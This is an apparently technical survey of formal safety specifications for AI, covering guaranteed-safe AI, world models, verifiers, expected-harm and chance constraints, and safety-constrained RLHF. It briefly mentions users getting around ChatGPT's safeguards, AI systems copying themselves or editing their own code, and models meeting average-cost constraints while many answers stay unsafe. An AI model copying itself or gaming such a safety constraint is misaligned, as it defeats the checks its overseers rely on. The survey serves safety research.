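# Expected-value, tail-risk and per-individual constraints in formal safety specifications

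## World models, safety specifications and harm to individuals

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of what an AI system may do to the world and how much risk of harm it may create. Such specifications are common for simpler machines. For example, a drone's controller may have to keep the drone inside a safe region, and a robot may have to keep its probability of a collision below some small number. Specifications are much harder to write for AI systems that act in more open settings, because somebody has to specify what counts as harm, how the system's actions lead to it, and how much risk is allowed.

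The limit can cap the average harm, the probability of a disaster, the severity of the worst outcomes, or the harm to any single person. Two systems can cause the same average harm even if one is certain to injure a particular person and the other exposes a town to a small risk of catastrophe. A limit may allow both systems or reject one of them, depending on what it caps.

Research on such specifications is called guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced it as a family of approaches that aim for quantitative safety guarantees, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it under "guaranteed safety by design". Its advocates start from the argument that testing can reveal faults in an AI system, but finding none gives little assurance about situations the testers did not try. For example, users found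 ways around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59m into a programme of this kind. Its *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a focus on general verification tools and cybersecurity, with £22m for eight projects. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the programme changed course because AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected and because a timely international consensus on deploying powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper" had become less likely.

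### The three parts

A guaranteed-safe AI system has a policy, a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions, given what it has observed. The world model is a mathematical description of how those actions change the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and at what level of risk. The verifier is the procedure that proves or bounds how far the policy satisfies the specification in the world model.

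Suppose an AI system doses the water of a town of 1,000 people for a year. Without a world model, a specification could only constrain how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example by limiting how far a valve may open at a given sensor reading. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, an earlier thesis of the ARIA programme, says that such rules can express some useful properties, such as robustness to maliciously altered inputs, but not physical safety. Injuries happen outside the system, so a specification requiring that the dosing injure nobody needs a model in which chemicals travel through pipes and people drink the water.

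Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to have enough detail to express the specification and to cover every future effect that bears on it, overestimating the range of possible effects where that is feasible. The model can leave out the rest. Engineers have built such models by hand for aircraft controllers. Human behaviour is harder to model because nobody has a model of it that is both accurate and easy to inspect, and a probability for each thing a resident might do with the tap would often be a guess. The paper proposes that the model include a set of possible behaviours for each person, without ranking them by likelihood, and that the verifier check the specification against every one of them. A world model in this framework has to handle both this kind of uncertainty, called Knightian, and uncertainty with probabilities, called Bayesian.

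A safety specification also differs from the reward functions used in much of machine learning. A reward function scores behaviour, and training raises that score, whereas a specification defines what is acceptable. It can forbid a system to copy itself to external computers or to modify its own source code, two examples given in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, an Alignment Forum post in which one of the authors presented the paper. It can also contain statements that reward functions typically cannot express. Some concern probabilities over time, for instance that the chlorine level stays in range all year with probability at least 0.99. Others are counterfactual and compare what happens with what would have happened had the system acted differently.

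Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the guarantees they provide, from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof concise enough for humans to read and check. They count levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 9, the verifier produces a sound bound, meaning the true probability of failure is never higher than the bound. An ordinary formal proof is the special case in which the bound is zero. These guarantees are relative to the world model, so a proof applies to the real world only as far as the world behaves like the model.

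How practical this is depends largely on the size of the model. Delgrange (2026) observes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that algorithms which construct policies with guarantees need explicit, finite models and must explore large state spaces exhaustively, which makes them impractical in open-ended domains. The paper presents world models that a system learns and a verifier can still analyse as a research agenda. A town of 1,000 people with a handful of possible injuries is a toy model by comparison, but it is useful here because every part of it can be inspected.

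### The formal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues formalize the three parts in an appendix. Let A be the set of actions, O the set of observations and S the set of states of the world. For the waterworks, an action is a valve setting, an observation is a batch of sensor readings, and a state includes the condition of the water and the health of the residents. Let Δ(X) be the set of probability distributions over a set X, and Pow(X) the set of all subsets of X. Let Π be the set of all policies and M the set of all world models.

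- A policy is a function π: (O × A)* × O → Δ(A). It takes the full sequence of past observations and actions, together with the latest observation, and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A policy may therefore act at random.
- A world model is a function m: S × A → Pow(Δ(O × S)). It takes the current state and the chosen action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. If the set has one member, this is an ordinary probabilistic model. If it has several, it can be a credal set, a set of distributions for cases in which nobody can justify a single one.
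- A safety specification is a function ψ: Π × M → [0, 1]. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
- A verifier is an algorithm V_ψ: Π × M → Pow([0, 1]). It computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of values, which might be a single number or a range.

A guaranteed-safe AI system is then a combination ⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩ in which the verifier's answer lies in some permissible set. The verifier may also run indefinitely and keep improving its estimate. (The printed condition for this case has the set of values grow with time, where increasing accuracy calls for it to shrink. It looks like a slip.)

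The policy selects a valve setting, the world model gives the probabilities of what happens next, and the policy selects another setting based on the new readings. Repeating this for a year from a given starting state produces a probability distribution over complete histories of the town, called outcomes, or a set of such distributions if the model contains credal sets.

The specification is a function of the policy π and the model m, so it can depend on the whole distribution of histories they produce. Constraints on risk require this, because no single history of the town can show whether the probability of a mass poisoning was below one in a thousand.

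A limit on expected harm fits the format. If at most one serious injury is counted per resident, the expected number of injuries in the year lies between 0 and 1,000. Dividing that number by 1,000 and subtracting the result from 1 gives ψ. If the town accepts up to two expected injuries a year, the permissible set is the interval from 0.998 to 1. If the verifier returns the range 0.9985 to 0.9995, the policy meets the limit, because every value in that range is permissible. A range of 0.997 to 0.9995 includes values below 0.998, so it doesn't establish that the limit is met, and somebody must find a tighter proof or a safer policy.

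The definition does not specify which quantity ψ should measure or how large the permissible set should be. Dalrymple and colleagues write only that the specification encodes society's risk criteria, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, noting that specifications embody choices about acceptable risk and that the people affected need to see those choices as legitimate.

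### Why specifications must be bounded

Dalrymple and colleagues use the interval [0, 1] in the definition to rule out specifications that evaluate the state of the world on an unbounded scale. A footnote explains that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". This is impossible on an unbounded scale. If a system's score rises without limit as it produces more of some good, there is always more to gain, and any extra resource or drastic measure that raises the score is worth taking. Once a system reaches the top of a bounded scale, the specification gives it no reason to go further.

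A bounded reward function passes this test and is a special case of a specification. A measure of harm can also pass if the measure is bounded. Injuries in a town of fixed size have a natural maximum, but financial losses may not, in which case expected loss cannot serve directly as ψ. The specification can instead use the probability that losses stay below a threshold, which always lies between 0 and 1, or a binary value that equals 1 when expected loss is within the limit and 0 otherwise.

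Bounding ψ does not by itself keep a system from pursuing ever smaller reductions in risk. In the waterworks calculation, ψ reaches 1 only when expected injuries are exactly zero, so a system instructed to maximize ψ would keep reducing risk however much this disrupted the water supply. This is avoided only if the system may stop at 0.998. The permissible set allows it to stop there, and the yes-or-no version builds the same stopping point into ψ itself.

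Stopping at a limit also has a drawback. In the discussion under the Alignment Forum post, one contributor gave one catastrophic event per millennium as an example of a reasonable risk threshold. Another replied that most ways of staying under such a threshold might still be highly undesirable, since a specification does not capture everything people care about. This seems correct, because a limit on harm rules out unacceptable policies but does not rank the acceptable ones, so anything else people want from the system has to come from something other than the limit.

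### Harm to a person and harm in total

The harm to person i in a given outcome is h_i, which is never negative, so a benefit to one resident cannot cancel an injury to another. Total harm in that outcome is the sum over all n people, H = h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n. Defining harm is a separate problem, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition in terms of causal models. For the town, one unit of harm is one serious injury.

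Each type of limit has a short formula in terms of h_i and H. E is the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and P is probability.

- Expected-harm bound: E[H] ≤ d. Average total harm may not exceed d.
- Chance constraint: P(H > k) ≤ δ. The probability that total harm exceeds the threshold k may not be greater than δ.
- CVaR bound: CVaR_α(H) ≤ c. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average total harm in the worst fraction α of outcomes, may not exceed c.
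- Individual risk bound: E[h_i] ≤ ρ for every person i. Nobody's expected harm, judged before the outcome is known, may exceed ρ.
- Individual worst-case bound: h_i ≤ τ for every person i in every outcome the world model allows. Nobody may suffer more than τ, however improbable the outcome.

The fraction α, also called the tail mass, is a probability, not a count of scenarios. With α = 0.01, the CVaR bound concerns the worst outcomes whose combined probability is one per cent.

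The individual risk bound compares people's prospects at the start of the year, before anyone knows who will fall ill. The individual worst-case bound applies to what actually happens to them, and it depends only on which outcomes are possible in the model, not on how probable they are.

Published descriptions of guaranteed-safe AI tend to illustrate the idea with a single form of limit, which is in effect a chance constraint. Dalrymple's example is an upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences, and Ammann's is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The formal definition allows all five limits, since each can at least be written as a yes-or-no ψ.

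### Few people or few outcomes

A grid can represent these harms, with one row for each possible outcome and one column for each resident. Each cell holds h_i, the harm to that resident in that outcome. Adding up a row gives H for that outcome. Averaging a column, with each row weighted by its probability, gives the expected harm to that resident.

Harm can be concentrated in this grid in two ways, so the word "concentrated" is ambiguous on its own. Most of the harm may fall on a few people, and so sit in a few columns. For example, a resident with a rare sensitivity to a water additive might bear all of the harm, year after year. That harm is certain, and its victim can be identified beforehand. Alternatively, most of the harm may occur in a few outcomes, and so sit in a few rows. A stuck valve might poison the whole town in one year out of a thousand and harm no one in the other years.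 Everybody then runs the same small risk, and if the harm occurs, it affects all of them together.

Harm can be concentrated in a few people or in a few outcomes, and neither kind of concentration implies the other. Harm from a valve failure that can only reach one street is concentrated in both ways. Minor accidents that strike different residents at unrelated times spread harm across many people and many outcomes.

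The first three limits in the list depend on the grid only through its row totals, because H is all that appears in their formulas. The two individual bounds depend on the columns. The expected-harm bound has a foot in both camps, since the average of the row totals always equals the sum of the column averages:

E[H] = E[h_1] + E[h_2] + … + E[h_n].

The equation holds whether residents' injuries are independent, perfectly correlated or anything in between. It makes expected harm easy to calculate, but it also means that E[H] does not depend on how harm is arranged within the grid.

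### Four policies for one town

Four policies for the waterworks illustrate this. Under each policy, a person suffers at most one serious injury during the year, so the policies differ only in who is injured and in which outcomes. The numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

Policy A gives each of the 1,000 residents an independent 0.001 chance of injury. It could be a dosing rule that occasionally causes a severe reaction, with no link between cases. By the equation above, expected harm is the sum of 1,000 individual expectations of 0.001, which is 1. The actual number of injuries varies across outcomes.

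Policy B's dosing rule suits every resident except one, whom it is certain to injure. The world model identifies that resident before the year begins. H equals 1 in every outcome, so its average is 1.

Under Policy C, the stuck-valve case, all 1,000 residents are injured with probability 0.001, and otherwise nobody is. Expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 0, which is again 1.

Policy D injures exactly one person, chosen from the 1,000 with equal probability. For example, each house might have one occupant, and the system might have to flush one house connection a year with a strong solution that injures the occupant. The system picks the house at random, which the formal definition of a policy allows. Whichever house it picks, one person is injured, so H is 1 in every outcome and E[H] is 1.

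| Policy | Who is injured | Calculation of E[H] |
|---|---|---|
| A | each resident independently, with probability 0.001 | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 |
| B | one known resident, for certain | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| C | all 1,000 residents with probability 0.001, otherwise nobody | 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 1 |
| D | exactly one resident, drawn at random | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Policies B, C and D can each be represented by a grid of 1,000 equally likely rows and 1,000 columns, with injuries in 1,000 of the million cells. Under B the injuries fill one column, under C they fill one row, and under D each row and each column contains exactly one. Policy A needs 2^1000 rows of unequal probability, because any group of residents might fall ill, but the probability-weighted average is still one injury per row.

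## Bounds on expected harm

The expected-harm bound, E[H] ≤ d, is a popular safety constraint in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns its policy from rewards. The bound is mathematically convenient because a computer can find the best policy that meets it when the world model is small enough.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Bounds on expected harm are usually formulated in a constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as having a set of states, a set of actions and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each action in each state has a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). The best policy has the highest expected total reward among those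 whose expected total cost is at most a limit d.

For the waterworks, let the state be just the condition of the water. The reward is the amount of clean water the town gets, and the cost is the expected number of serious injuries that a valve setting causes that day. The expected total cost over the year is then E[H]. In guaranteed-safe AI terms, the world model has a single probability distribution for each state and action, and the policy can observe the state directly.

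If the process never ends, the totals may be infinite. The standard solution is to multiply rewards and costs by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step that passes. This is a strange way to treat injuries, because a policy can meet the bound by postponing harm. With γ = 0.99 per day, an injury a year from now counts about a fortieth as much as one today. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) lists a constraint on mean cost per step as an alternative. The town's problem ends after a year, so it needs no discounting.

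### The linear program

A policy affects expected harm only through how often it produces each combination of state and action. Let x_t(s, a) be the probability that on day t the world is in state s and the system chooses action a. These probabilities form the policy's occupancy measure. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that expected total reward is the sum of x_t(s, a) × r(s, a) over all days, states and actions. Expected harm is the same sum with c in place of r.

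Only some sets of numbers can come from a policy. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the conditions, which amount to bookkeeping for probability. With them, the whole problem becomes:

- maximize Σ x_t(s, a) r(s, a), summed over t, s and a
- subject to the harm limit, Σ x_t(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d
- on day 1, Σ_a x_1(s, a) must equal the probability of starting in state s
- on every later day, Σ_a x_t(s, a) must equal Σ P(s | s′, a′) x_{t−1}(s′, a′), the probability of arriving in s from the day before
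- no x_t(s, a) may be negative.

Every line is linear in x, so this is a linear program, which known algorithms solve in time polynomial in its size. The solution also gives the policy. In state s on day t, the system chooses action a with probability x_t(s, a) divided by the sum of x_t(s, b) over all actions b. In states it never reaches, it may take any action.

The size of the model limits this approach. A waterworks with 100 water conditions and 10 valve settings needs 1,000 variables per day, which is easy to handle. If the state also has to record which of the 1,000 residents are already ill, the number of states grows by a factor of 2^1000, and an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states is too slow to use.

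Discounted processes have a similar program, in which x(s, a) is a discounted count of visits. Kushwaha and colleagues multiply this count by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1, but leave the factor out of the harm limit. Taken literally, their program would allow 100 times the intended harm when γ = 0.99. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) avoids this problem by using the count without the factor.

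### A case with one state

Suppose there is only one state and the system has to choose between two treatments. The fast one has reward 10 and expected harm 0.02, the slow one has reward 6 and no harm, and the bound on expected harm is 0.01. If x is the probability of choosing the fast treatment, the system maximizes 10x + 6(1 − x) subject to 0.02x ≤ 0.01. The constraint limits x to at most 0.5, and the reward rises with x, so the best policy chooses each treatment with probability 0.5 and has an expected reward of 8. Always choosing the slow treatment would give a reward of 6.

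Kushwaha and colleagues connect the need for random choices with having several constraints, but one constraint is enough to require them here. The policy meets the bound before the system draws a treatment, but if the system draws the fast one, expected harm rises to 0.02, twice the limit. This matters little if the system draws again every day, because the harm averages out over time. If the decision is made only once, the town might reasonably object that it set the limit to avoid the fast treatment.

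The linear program requires an explicit model of the world, which many learning systems lack. Their designers often subtract a penalty λ × c(s, a) from the reward instead, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The training algorithm raises λ while expected harm is above d and lowers it while harm is below d. In the example, the fast treatment then scores 10 − 0.02λ and the slow one 6. The fast one scores higher if λ is below 200, the slow one scores higher if λ is above 200, and they tie at 200. This value is also the rate at which reward increases with permitted harm, so permitting an extra 0.001 of harm would add 0.2 to the reward. But no fixed penalty singles out the equal mix, because every mix scores the same at the tie.

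*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this. When the task is to maximize one reward while keeping another above a threshold, no single reward function ranks all policies correctly, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. Skalse and Abate require a correct ranking of all policies, not just the best one, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and has to compare imperfect ones. A bound on expected harm is a constraint of this kind, so it generally has to stay separate from the reward.

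### What linearity gives

Expected harm adds up across components and periods, as it does across residents. If dosing causes 0.4 expected injuries a year, valve failures 0.3 and pipe flushing 0.2, the total is 0.9, even if the accidents tend to happen on the same night. Engineers can therefore split a limit of 1 expected injury a year into budgets that three teams verify separately, without estimating how the accidents are correlated. A limit on the probability of many injuries is harder to split, because that probability depends on whether the accidents coincide.

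Linearity lets us add expected harms without knowing how the harms are correlated. We still need to know how their causes interact, so each figure must describe the component as it operates alongside the others. For example, two additives may each be harmless alone but toxic together, in which case adding their separately measured harms gives zero when the true figure is higher.

With a credal set, the verifier has to use the highest expected harm under any distribution in the set, and these maxima may not add exactly. For example, a contaminated main might supply either the north or the south of the town, with no basis for assigning probabilities, and cause one expected injury in whichever half it supplies. The highest expected harm is 1 for the north, 1 for the south, and still only 1 for the whole town. Adding the maxima can overstate total expected harm but never understate it, so separate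 budgets remain safe, though they are sometimes stricter than necessary.

### What the average hides

All four of the town's policies have an expected harm of 1, so they all satisfy the bound E[H] ≤ d if d is at least 1, and all violate it if d is lower. No choice of d can therefore separate Policy B, which is certain to injure one known resident, from Policy C, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning everybody.

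A limit on the average does provide some protection against large harms, and Markov's inequality gives the amount. Let a now be any positive level of harm, and define a variable that equals a when H ≥ a and 0 otherwise. H is never smaller than this variable, because H cannot be negative. The variable's average, a × P(H ≥ a), is therefore at most E[H], and dividing by a gives

P(H ≥ a) ≤ E[H] / a.

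With E[H] = 1, the probability of at least 10 injuries is at most 0.1, the probability of at least 100 is at most 0.01, and the probability of 1,000 is at most 0.001. Policy C injures 1,000 residents with probability exactly 0.001, so no stronger guarantee at a = 1,000 can follow from the mean alone. The bounds at the other levels cannot be tightened either. For example, a policy that injures 100 residents with probability 0.01, and otherwise injures no one, also has expected harm of 1. For Policy A the inequality is extremely loose, since the true probability of at least 10 injuries is about one in ten million, but showing this requires knowing that the injuries are independent, which cannot be inferred from the mean.

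*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026), a paper on language models, proves a matching result. For any mean μ, any threshold k above μ and any probability δ for which δ × k is less than μ, there is a non-negative harm whose mean is at most μ and which exceeds k with probability at least δ. The proof sets harm to slightly more than k with probability δ and to zero otherwise. In the town, a policy that injures 110 residents with probability 0.009, and otherwise nobody, has an expected harm of 0.99 and passes.

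### When the expectation is infinite or unknown

These calculations assume that the mean is finite, which must be true for injuries in the town but need not be for financial losses. For example, if an accident costs 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, each possibility contributes 1 to the expected loss. There are infinitely many possibilities, so the expected loss is infinite, even though half of such accidents cost only 2. If gains are counted as negative losses, the expected gains and expected losses can both be infinite, and then the overall expectation is undefined.

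If an accident is assigned infinite harm, any finite bound on expected harm rules out every policy with some chance of causing it. The bound therefore treats a policy that risks such an accident every day the same as one that risks it once a century.

Other heavy-tailed losses have a finite mean that is hard to estimate. Suppose the probability that a loss exceeds z is z^(−b) for every z ≥ 1. The mean is b/(b − 1) if b is above 1, and infinite otherwise. It is 2 when b = 2, 11 when b = 1.1 and 101 when b = 1.01. It would be very hard to tell from accident records whether b is 1.1 or 1.01, but the expected harm differs by a factor of about nine. A specification can cap the loss, say by counting everything above a million as a million. This makes the expectation finite, but a loss of a billion then counts the same as a loss of a million.

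### Average cost in language models

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies an expected-harm bound to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score well. In Safe RLHF, people judge separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. The method trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the resulting problem as maximizing expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below d, where both averages run over prompts and answers. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit during training.

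Many researchers limit expected cost because a stricter rule, which would keep the cost of every possible answer below zero, is hard to achieve with neural networks, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that even the relaxed limit comes without a formal guarantee that the trained model satisfies it, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee.

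Costs in Safe RLHF also differ from harm in the town because they can be negative. A clearly safe answer gets a negative score and an unsafe one a positive score, so very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Markov's inequality does not apply to quantities that can be negative. If costs range from −10 to 10, a model that gives the safest possible answer half the time and the most harmful one the other half has an average cost of zero, which satisfies a limit of zero.

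A model can satisfy a constraint on average cost when very safe answers offset unsafe ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. They also tested a model that already satisfied the average constraint while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Unsurprisingly, further training under that constraint did not make it safer.

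Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost C with max(C, 0). A safe answer then counts as zero, however safe it is, so it can't offset an unsafe one. In each batch, the algorithm trains the model only for helpfulness on the safe answers. On the unsafe ones, it weighs helpfulness against cost, with a penalty that rises as long as unsafe answers keep appearing and never falls. Peng and colleagues prove that an idealized version is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe. The idealized penalty can grow without limit, but the algorithm caps it, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a trained model gives only safe answers.

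Replacing C with max(C, 0) also makes Markov's inequality usable again. If the average of max(C, 0) is at most 0.1, the probability of a cost of 5 or more is at most 0.02. If the average is zero, the probability of an unsafe answer is zero.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, another method that constrains average cost. They used two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. In the table, an answer counts as safe under the cost model if its cost is at most zero. GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

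| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
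| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF shows compensation most clearly. Its average cost is far below zero, but 23% of its answers are unsafe. RePO produced more safe answers than Safe RLHF on both models, according to both the cost model and GPT-4. But it also reached a lower average cost, so some of its advantage may come from stronger overall pressure towards safety rather than from the different form of its constraint. The cost model also guided the training, so GPT-4's lower figures are the more informative check.

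*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) attributes compensation to the average constraint's use of a single multiplier, λ, for all examples. The pressure on an answer that remains unsafe therefore eases once the average is low enough. The paper's method gives every training example its own limit and multiplier. Some of these limits may conflict with the task or be impossible to meet, so the method can relax the limit for an individual example, subject to a penalty that the designer sets. In tests on small language models, the paper reports smaller violations in the worst cases and largely unchanged performance. However, the multipliers apply only to training examples, so they put no direct pressure on answers to prompts outside the training data.

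Replacing a constraint on mean cost does not automatically make a model safer. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) compared a model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model, using seven ways of weighting the better and worse answers. The paper's cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. Five of the seven variants scored higher, up to 97%, but the other two scored 92% and 88%.

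Limits on expected cost remain common. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answers, without retraining it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a limit on expected cost as the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

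## Chance constraints: limits on the probability of harm

A chance constraint, P(H > k) ≤ δ, limits the probability that harm H exceeds a threshold k, so it can distinguish between policies with the same average harm. In the simplest case, k is zero, so any harm counts as a failure and the probability of reaching a harmful state must be at most δ. Programs called probabilistic model checkers can test this automatically, given a finite world model.

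### The constraint in temporal logic

Model checkers need the constraint in a formal language. One such language is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which expresses statements about the probability of events over time. In PCTL, a limit of 0.001 on the probability of ever poisoning the town is

P≤0.001 [ F poisoned ].

F means "eventually", and "poisoned" is a label the modeller attaches to certain states. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes a closely related language used by the model checker PRISM. In it, F≤365 restricts the event to the first 365 steps, and G means "always". The requirement that chlorine stay in range all year with probability at least 0.99 is written P≥0.99 [ G≤365 in_range ]. The operator U means "until", so P≥0.99 [ ¬supplied U tested ] requires that, with probability at least 0.99, somebody eventually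 tests the water and the system supplies none before then.

If the policy is fixed and every event has a probability, the model checker computes a single probability of harm and compares it with the limit. But a world model may leave some choices open, such as what residents do with their taps. For such models, Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish verification from synthesis. Verification requires the formula to hold however the open choices are made, so the highest possible probability of harm must be at most δ. Synthesis looks for one way of making the choices that satisfies the formula. Verification suits choices made by residents, and synthesis suits choices made by the AI system. If both kinds are open, the model becomes a game between the system and its surroundings.

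### How a model checker computes the probability

Suppose one valve can poison the town. When the valve is sound, the next inspection clears it for the rest of the year with probability 0.9 and otherwise finds it sticking. If it is sticking, a contractor repairs or replaces it, and nobody has a basis for assigning a probability to that choice. A repair makes the valve sound again with probability 0.99 and poisons the town with probability 0.01. A replacement ends the danger with probability 0.995 and poisons the town with probability 0.005.

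The model checker assigns each state s a value x(s), the highest probability of reaching harm from there. Harmful states have the value 1. States from which harm is unreachable have the value 0, and a search of the model's graph finds them. Every other state satisfies

x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′),

where a is an open choice and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For the valve this gives two equations:

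- x(sound) = 0.1 × x(sticking)
- x(sticking) = max(0.01 + 0.99 × x(sound), 0.005)

Repair is the more dangerous choice. Solving the equations gives a probability of harm of about 0.0111 for a sticking valve and 0.00111 for a sound one, so the model fails verification against a limit of 0.001. The first time the valve sticks contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the excess comes from repaired valves that stick again. Always replacing the valve would lower the probability for a sound valve to 0.0005, so synthesis would succeed if the AI system made the choice instead of the contractor.

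Model checkers usually solve larger models by value iteration, which sets the unknown values to 0 and repeatedly recomputes them all from the equations. After n rounds, each value is the highest probability of reaching harm within n steps, so the method also handles deadlines. When there is no deadline, the values approach the true probability from below, so stopping early understates the risk. After two rounds, the value for the sound valve is exactly 0.001, which would pass, and the third round leaves it unchanged.

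Interval iteration avoids this by running a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases. The checker first has to merge groups of states in which the process could circle forever, or the upper sequence may settle above the true probability. The true probability always lies between the two sequences. For the sound valve, nine rounds place it between 0.00110 and 0.00112. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) gives a relative gap of one in a thousand or one in a million as a common stopping point.

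Model checkers are complicated programs with bugs and rounding errors. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues therefore have the checker output a certificate that a much simpler program can test (*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, 2025). For an upper bound on the probability of harm, the certificate is a list of values, one per state, none of which increases when the equations are applied once. Values that pass this test are at least as high as the true probabilities. In the example, 0.0012 for sound and 0.012 for sticking pass, because 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.0012 and 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 = 0.011188, which is below 0.012. This proves that the risk is at most 0.0012, regardless of how the values were computed.

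Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and generated a formally verified certificate checker. Ordinary rounding often invalidated the certificates that interval iteration produced, but always rounding in the safe direction made many of them valid. Such certificates provide the sound bound that Dalrymple and colleagues want from a verifier, although a further margin is needed if the world model is uncertain or estimated from limited tests.

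For simple "eventually" properties, linear programming does the computation in time polynomial in the number of states, whereas value iteration can need exponentially many rounds but is often faster in practice (*Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). Long deadlines are harder. A deadline of 365 days takes only 365 rounds, but each digit added to the deadline multiplies the rounds by about ten. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that this cannot be avoided in general, since even deciding which first action is best for reaching a target before such a deadline takes exponential time in the worst case.

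### Thresholds on accumulated harm

A limit such as P(H > 10) ≤ 0.01 is harder to check than a limit on the probability of reaching a harmful state, because injuries may accumulate over many days and the current condition of the water doesn't indicate how many have already occurred. The usual solution is to add a harm counter to the state and label a state as harmful when the counter passes 10. The counter needs only twelve values, 0 to 10 and "more than 10", because the constraint doesn't depend on how far harm exceeds the threshold. A model with 100 water conditions grows to 1,200 states, which is still small. This assumes that future risk depends on how many residents have been injured and not on which ones.

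Tracking money requires even more states. If the town limits the probability of losing more than £10 million and the model counts losses in pence, the counter needs about a billion values. The 100 water conditions then become about 100 billion states, even though the threshold in pence has only ten digits.

Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, studied how much of this growth is unavoidable. They asked whether some policy keeps total cost within a budget with at least a given probability. With a counter, the time needed is polynomial in the budget, and hence exponential in the number of its digits. Their results depend on whether the model contains open choices and whether a state can recur:

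| World model | Complexity of the budget problem |
|---|---|
| no open choices, no state recurs | PP-complete |
| no open choices, states may recur | in PSPACE, and at least as hard as a problem called PosSLP |
| open choices, no state recurs | PSPACE-complete |
| open choices, states may recur | EXP-complete |

PP contains every problem in NP, including many hard scheduling and routing problems, so researchers believe that even the problem in the first row has no polynomial-time algorithm. PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory but may take exponential time, and EXP-complete problems provably take exponential time in the worst case. The last row covers conditions that can combine several inequalities, such as a cost that is at most 5 or between 8 and 10. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem is easier with a single threshold. By comparison, expected total cost can be computed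 in polynomial time.

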